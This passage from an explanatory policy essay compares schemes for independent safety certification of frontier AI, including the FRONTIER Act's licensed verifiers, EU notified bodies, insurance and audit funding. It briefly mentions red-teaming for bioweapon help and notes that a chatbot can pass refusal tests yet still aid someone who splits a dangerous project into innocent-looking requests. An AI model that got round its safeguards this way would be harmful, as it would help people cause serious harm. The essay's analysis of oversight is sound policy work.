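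The bill bans result-dependent fees for the yearly audit but doesn't repeat the ban for IVOs. It leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations, which are supposed to ensure that IVOs are adequately independent of the AI industry and would require them to disclose their funding sources. Ensuring that independence will be difficult because only a few AI developers have to hire an IVO. If six developers were split evenly among three IVOs, each IVO would have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its income from assessments.

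### What happens to an IVO's report

The FRONTIER Act gives a developer much less control over an IVO's verdict than certified parties have in most issuer-pays arrangements. An IVO would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, at the same time. A developer therefore couldn't commission several reports and submit only the best.

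The bill also sets deadlines for dealing with the findings. If an IVO reported problems, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix them. The IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of the IVO's report, the developer would have to send the government a summary that included this opinion and publish a copy of the report.

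The published copy could leave out trade secrets and details that might endanger security or public safety. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a deletion they considered too broad, and the Under Secretary would have to review it within 30 days. The Under Secretary could also ask for the full report. The report would also have to include any serious limit on what the IVO was allowed to see.

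An IVO would also have duties between reports. If it decided that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to suspend work on the model.

A developer could still influence an IVO's verdict before it is final. The bill doesn't stop an IVO from discussing a draft with its client, or a developer from replacing its IVO shortly before a report is due, though regulations could restrict both. Lennox found late dismissals of this kind among companies shopping for a better audit opinion.

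The auditor's yearly report goes first to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send one to the government. The developer can't legally suppress a finished report, but the government learns the findings later than it would from an IVO.

### Repeat assessments, licences and lawsuits

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, check whether a developer had fixed a problem, or follow up on an incident. This would amount to a back-check if a different IVO did the work. But the bill doesn't require a different one, and the Under Secretary could tell the developer to obtain the assessment. The bill also doesn't require the government to repeat a random share of assessments each year, as the researchers in Gujarat did.

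The main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. Other grounds for revocation include a misleading application, outdated methods and a loss of independence.

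This resembles the "vigilant" payment in the model by Bova and colleagues, which a private regulator keeps unless it misses unsafe behaviour. An IVO has a reason to report a problem even if that annoys the client, because reporting protects its licence if something later goes wrong. As in the model, this incentive works only if somebody discovers what the IVO missed.

An IVO that held a licence at the time of the assessment would be immune from claims for losses that result from a catastrophic risk of the model. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". An IVO that followed the bill's rules and the Under Secretary's guidance couldn't be guilty of wilful misconduct.

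Suppose an IVO knowingly approves inadequate safeguards for a model, which then shuts down a payment network, causing $2 billion in losses but no injuries. The businesses that lost money couldn't sue the IVO. The bill forbids an IVO from knowingly making a serious false statement in a report but sets no fine for doing so, although it sets fines for developers of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

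An IVO could subcontract parts of its work to specialists, but it would remain responsible for the whole assessment. The subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. These provisions address the kind of subcontracting behind the Ali Enterprises certificate. But because the IVO would be immune from most lawsuits, its responsibility would mostly mean that it could lose its licence.

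Congress would also get a yearly report from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are of the AI industry.

### Where the federal bills stand

Congress has not passed any of these measures. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to two House committees on 23 July 2026 and was still pending in September. Trahan has since produced a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte, who co-led the original, is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

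The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, an important change from the July bill, which would have barred states from imposing their own third-party audit duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. That ban would have threatened the Illinois law more than SB 813, which imposes no duties on developers.

Under the July text, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules, and developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the department took the full 180 days, no developer would need an IVO before the middle of 2028.

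There are two competing proposals to the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs, but would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain.

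The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three in which the developer wouldn't choose who tests its models, and the only one that currently has sponsors from both parties. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

### Europe's notified bodies

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies on notified bodies, the same kind of private certifier that approved PIP's breast implants. If a product such as a medical device already needs a notified body's approval, that body must also assess any AI in the product that the Act treats as high-risk. A notified body must also assess some biometric systems, which do things like identify people by their faces, unless the developer has followed official technical standards. Developers of most other high-risk systems, including hiring software, do the assessment themselves.

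The developer chooses and pays the notified body, but the Act makes it harder to shop for a lenient one than SB 813 does. A developer seeking a certificate for a biometric system has to declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body. A notified body that refuses a certificate has to tell the others. The developer can still apply elsewhere, but the next notified body should know about the refusal.

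The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The most capable general-purpose models don't need a certificate from a notified body. Their developers have to evaluate them, and the Commission can also evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission, not the developer, chooses these experts. Its power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to using independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

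### The White House accord

A voluntary accord with no legal force may provide the first test of outside safety auditors across the leading American AI developers. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). On 3 December the leaders of the president's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

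OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are due to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The deadlines for safety control standards and board reviews fall in January, so the companies are supposed to choose their auditors before they have to settle those standards.

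## The dispute over competing AI certifiers

The IVO model's designers want developers to choose among certifiers because they expect competition to produce better safety tests than a government agency would. Critics think competition will make certifiers lenient. There is little evidence from AI, so both sides argue mostly from the record of older industries and from what they think governments do badly.

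### The case for competition

The idea comes mainly from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) identifies two faults in existing approaches to regulating AI. Legislators and agencies can't turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough. But leaving the requirements to industry creates a "democratic deficit", because engineers then settle questions that voters should decide. For example, an international standards body has published statistical measures of bias in AI, although courts and legislatures normally decide what counts as discrimination. The public also has to pay to read such documents. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards the body had produced by summer 2022.

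Hadfield and Clark's remedy is the regulatory market that Bova and colleagues modelled. A government might set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars and leave the methods to licensed private regulators. One regulator could analyse data from its clients' cars to spot dangerous behaviour, while another could rely on written rules and inspections. Car makers would have to hire a regulator but could switch to whichever did the job more cheaply. In theory they couldn't shop for a lower standard, because a regulator would lose its licence if its clients had too many accidents. Hadfield and Clark expect this market to attract investment in monitoring tools that a public agency would be unlikely to build.

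*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, which Fathom later turned into model legislation. A developer could opt into yearly audits by a licensed private body. In return, people harmed when someone misused its model couldn't sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball wants several private bodies partly out of distrust of a single regulator. AI companies could sway a single regulator because it would depend on them for technical knowledge. Professions that AI threatens, such as law, medicine and teaching, could also sway it, and might lobby for a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball also expects a government regulator to be slow to adopt new technology and short of money. For example, the office that enforces American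 export controls on AI chips has outdated computer systems and too small a budget, even though it often has support from both parties. Ball adds that we don't usually entrust valuable services to a monopoly, and that it may be unwise to give anyone absolute control over something as powerful as AI.

Competing certifiers would only partly solve these problems, because in Ball's plan a single public commission would still license them all. AI companies and worried professions could lobby the commission instead. Ball would limit the damage by denying the commission broad rulemaking powers. But an official who wanted to pressure a developer could still threaten its certifier's licence. The recent changes at the PCAOB show how much an administration can do by replacing an overseer's board.

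Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* predicts a "race to the top", in which developers gain customers by earning a trusted seal. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a workshop in February 2026, extends the prediction to certifiers, which would compete to offer better evaluations. This could happen if customers know which certifiers are strict and prefer the systems they approve. S&P won business from safe insurers in this way. Such competition is less likely if developers need a certificate only to satisfy a law, as many bond issuers needed a rating above a threshold. Speakers at the workshop said industry demand for independent assurance was still weak.

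Fathom partly accepts the distinction. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that participation should be compulsory where the risks are catastrophic, but that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary certification "more naturally".

### Whether developers would choose lenient certifiers

Weil expects IVOs to cater to developers, and developers to shop for the most lenient IVO. He doubts that an IVO's fear for its reputation and licence would outweigh the pressure from clients.

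Ball's answer is a form of collective punishment. If the government revoked a certifier's licence, all of its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $10 million a year, the protection is worth $200 million, and the developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would lead the government to revoke the certifier's licence. If the developer is the only client, its expected loss is $4 million a year, which is less than it saves. But if the certifier has two other clients with the same risk, the chance of losing the licence rises to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The expected loss is then $11.8 million, and a stricter certifier is the better choice.

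But the threat of revocation becomes harder to carry out as a certifier gains clients. Revoking its licence could expose several leading developers to lawsuits at once, and a government worried about competition with China might decide against it. Developers might even feel safer with a lenient certifier because so many others use it. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. Hadfield and Clark would also let governments suspend licences or attach conditions to them, which officials would probably be more willing to do.

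Weil also objects to the legal protection itself, because it gives developers a reason to do only what earns the certificate. Suppose a $1 million fix would prevent $5 million of expected harm from misuse, but the certifier doesn't require it. A developer that had to pay for the harm would make the fix, but a protected one might not.

Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to make developers careful. Only about half the compensation in American injury and damage cases reaches the victims, courts award very different sums for similar harms, and people tend to sue the richest company involved. These criticisms are reasonable, but they don't give the protected developer a reason to make the fix. One of Ball's weaker versions would help because it ends full protection when damage exceeds a threshold such as $500 million. California dropped the protection from SB 813, so this objection matters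 less there than it did in 2025.

Hadfield and Clark argue that the rating agencies failed because they were shielded from liability for their errors and no government body formally oversaw them. They also cite Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice after an underfunded regulator had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and conclude that private certification needs a well-funded public overseer. The evidence on company audits gives this some support, since auditors seem to have become stricter where the PCAOB could inspect them. But the FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic risks, which would recreate one of the conditions that Hadfield and Clark blame for the agencies' failure.

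### Whether a capable government would need certifiers

Supporters of IVOs say governments lack the expertise to regulate AI directly. Weil points out that a government needs much the same expertise to tell a careful IVO from a careless one. A government with that expertise could assess the developers itself.

Hadfield and Clark reply that overseeing private regulators is less work, because a government might have to watch five or ten of them instead of 1,000 AI companies. They add that the regulators would have a reason to report rivals that cheat. This argument holds for a large industry, such as companies that sell hiring software, but not for the most capable models, which may have no more developers than certifiers. Overseeing the certifiers would then save the government very little work.

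A better reply is that a government can check a sample. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings. Sampling saves labour, but the checkers still need to be skilled. Someone who repeats a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs to know nearly as much as the person who ran it first.

Governments may also be better at hiring such people than this debate suggests. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, making it larger than METR or Apollo. Ball accepts that the British and American institutes have recruited able people, and doesn't count recruitment among the problems unique to government. Hadfield and Clark's argument about innovation is stronger, because a public institute may be able to judge a new safety test without having much incentive to invent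 one. Private evaluators could therefore still be useful to a government that understands AI well.

### How AI differs from older markets

Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of their proposal, warned that two or three developers might be too few to sustain competing regulators. Their later version suggests limiting each regulator's market share and licensing the same regulators in many countries. A limit on market share would divide the few clients among more regulators, making each regulator more dependent on each of its clients. International licensing would bring more work but not many more clients, because the same developers sell their models around the world.

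The small number of developers does make back-checks easier. A government could re-examine every developer of the most capable models each year, whereas New York State could never retest every car its garages had passed.

It would first have to decide what to measure. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Anyone with the questions and access to the chatbot can repeat this test, so a false pass would be easy to expose. But a chatbot could pass and still help someone who split a dangerous project into innocent-looking requests.

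To guard against biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark suggest licensing companies that do "red-teaming", which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A company would qualify if its work justified "high confidence" that malicious users couldn't get the model to help them with such weapons, and an expert panel would decide what "high confidence" meant. Honest experts could disagree about this, as they do about bond ratings. Schwab (2026) notes in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that no authoritative standard exists for judging whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. Schwab wants New York to require third-party assessments of these frameworks now and have regulators write minimum criteria afterwards.

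The worst failures would also be too rare to show which certifiers are careless. Suppose each client of a careful certifier has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each client of a careless one has a 1% chance. If the careless certifier has three clients, there is about a 74% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in ten years, which would make its record look perfect. Langenbucher (2026) notes in *AI Gatekeepers* that reputation can fail to discipline certifiers when outsiders can't see their failures.

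Smaller incidents could provide earlier warnings. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, similar to those for aviation and medicines. Weil would have courts impose punitive damages for near misses, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened. Heavy damages would make developers more careful but could also make them less willing to reveal near misses. This is a serious drawback, because the public learned of the July 2026 break-ins largely from the companies.

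An AI system may also harm people who never bought or used it. Ball expects developers to protect their reputations to win business from large companies. This gives them a good reason to prevent errors and data leaks that would hurt those customers. It gives them less reason to prevent an attack on a hospital that isn't a customer, though a bad enough attack would probably worry customers too.

AI systems also change much faster than most certified products. Ball says developers update their models almost weekly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to expire once their assumptions no longer hold. Private certifiers may adapt to these changes faster than a government agency. But they would have to return repeatedly to the same developer, and factory auditors reported fewer violations on return visits. Automatic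 checks could reduce the need for close contact. One early tool, stampr-AI, looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint", which could alert outsiders that the developer has altered the model since its audit.

### Making insurers responsible

Weil would replace IVOs with insurers and require developers to insure themselves against harm they cause to others. The insurer could inspect the developer, hire outside evaluators and refuse to renew the policy unless the developer fixed a problem. As in Ronen's proposal for company audits, a lenient insurer would have to pay for its own mistakes.

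That incentive is limited by how much the insurer can pay. Suppose an insurer with $10 billion covers a developer that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can't lose more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $5 million to the insurer. Weil admits that for such extreme risks insurers "would have no more at stake than a paid auditor".

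Weil suggests several additions for these cases. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. If one leading developer caused a catastrophe, all of them could owe a share of the damage, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. This would give developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety. The government could also cover losses beyond what insurers can pay, as it does for terrorism. That would help victims but wouldn't by itself make anyone more careful.

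Weil also wants public oversight of the risks that insurance premiums don't reflect. Officials would need AI expertise to provide it, but Weil claims as an advantage of insurance that the government could supervise insurers without such expertise. The objection to IVOs therefore applies to part of this plan too.

Weil adds that many precautions prevent both ordinary and catastrophic losses. Measures such as protecting a model from theft do both, but expensive tests for biological-weapons knowledge might prevent very few ordinary claims.

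Insurers might also refuse to offer enough cover. Ball describes how uncertainty about lawsuits in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before there was any record of losses, and that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. These examples show that insurers will price new risks, but not that they price them correctly. AIG lost tens of billions of dollars on mortgage-related securities even though its own money was at risk.

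### Changing who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay for AI audits. Regulators could run a common fund, the industry could pay a levy, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could contribute. A 0.1% levy on developers with a combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, roughly the size of the British institute's budget.

A levy alone wouldn't stop a developer from choosing a more lenient certifier next time. Brundage and colleagues mention that an industry body could run the fund, but developers might then control the money together instead of separately.

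Brundage and colleagues recommend more research instead of any particular payment model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They also recommend standard contract terms that would make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. The paper's many contributors include both Ball and Weil, along with people from Fathom and a company that insures AI, although they don't all endorse everything in it.

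In 2022, Raji and colleagues saw significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or in paying auditors from a central fund. Either arrangement would be unusual among the mostly American audit schemes they surveyed. In all six schemes that used private third-party auditors, including those for organic food and children's products, the audited firm chose and paid the auditor. Regulators chose the auditor only in the four schemes that used public inspectors.

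The six private schemes also required accreditation, so accreditation alone doesn't stop clients from choosing their auditors. Schwab proposes accreditation as the main remedy for New York, but would also stop developers from choosing their own assessors after a transition of perhaps 18 months.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was for factory pollution. Apollo specializes in deception and SecureBio in biological risks, so a random draw could easily send the wrong experts. A regulator could assign a mixed team instead, but so few people are qualified that the same team might return every year, and it would depend on the regulator for work. That is better than depending on the developer if the regulator wants accurate results, but it gives the team a new reason to be lenient if the regulator would rather avoid bad news.

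Developers disagree about how much control over the choice of evaluator to give up. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, which would publish a review of their evaluations and risk reports. It also says that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and make sure they have enough funding and access. Anthropic (2026) gave the details in a framework that June. According to Fathom, the plan includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, and would let the government block a model if outside assessors found the risk unacceptable.

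Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the developer would keep more control by hiring its own auditor each year. Fathom calls this the weakest of the proposals it compared, because the auditor would not need a government licence with rules on financial independence. Fathom promotes licensed IVOs, so we would expect it to say this. Both developers would be subject to the rules they propose, so their plans are useful evidence of what they might accept, but not of what would keep an auditor honest.

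### A public inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors" similar to the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Raji and colleagues propose a similar board, which could make developers change auditors, stop auditors from selling other services to their clients and punish auditors that broke the rules.

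Langenbucher argues that strict liability, an idea developed for financial markets, doesn't suit AI certifiers. It would make a certifier pay for harm even if it had been careful. Langenbucher prefers to combine accreditation and independence rules, modelled on those for Europe's notified bodies, with a body inside the developer similar to an audit committee.

An inspector could work alongside any of the payment arrangements, including one in which developers choose and pay their evaluators. But if it saw only the evaluators' files, as the PCAOB sees only auditors' files, it couldn't tell whether the test results were true. If it could rerun a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model, it could estimate how often evaluators wrongly pass a model on those tests, which nobody can currently do.
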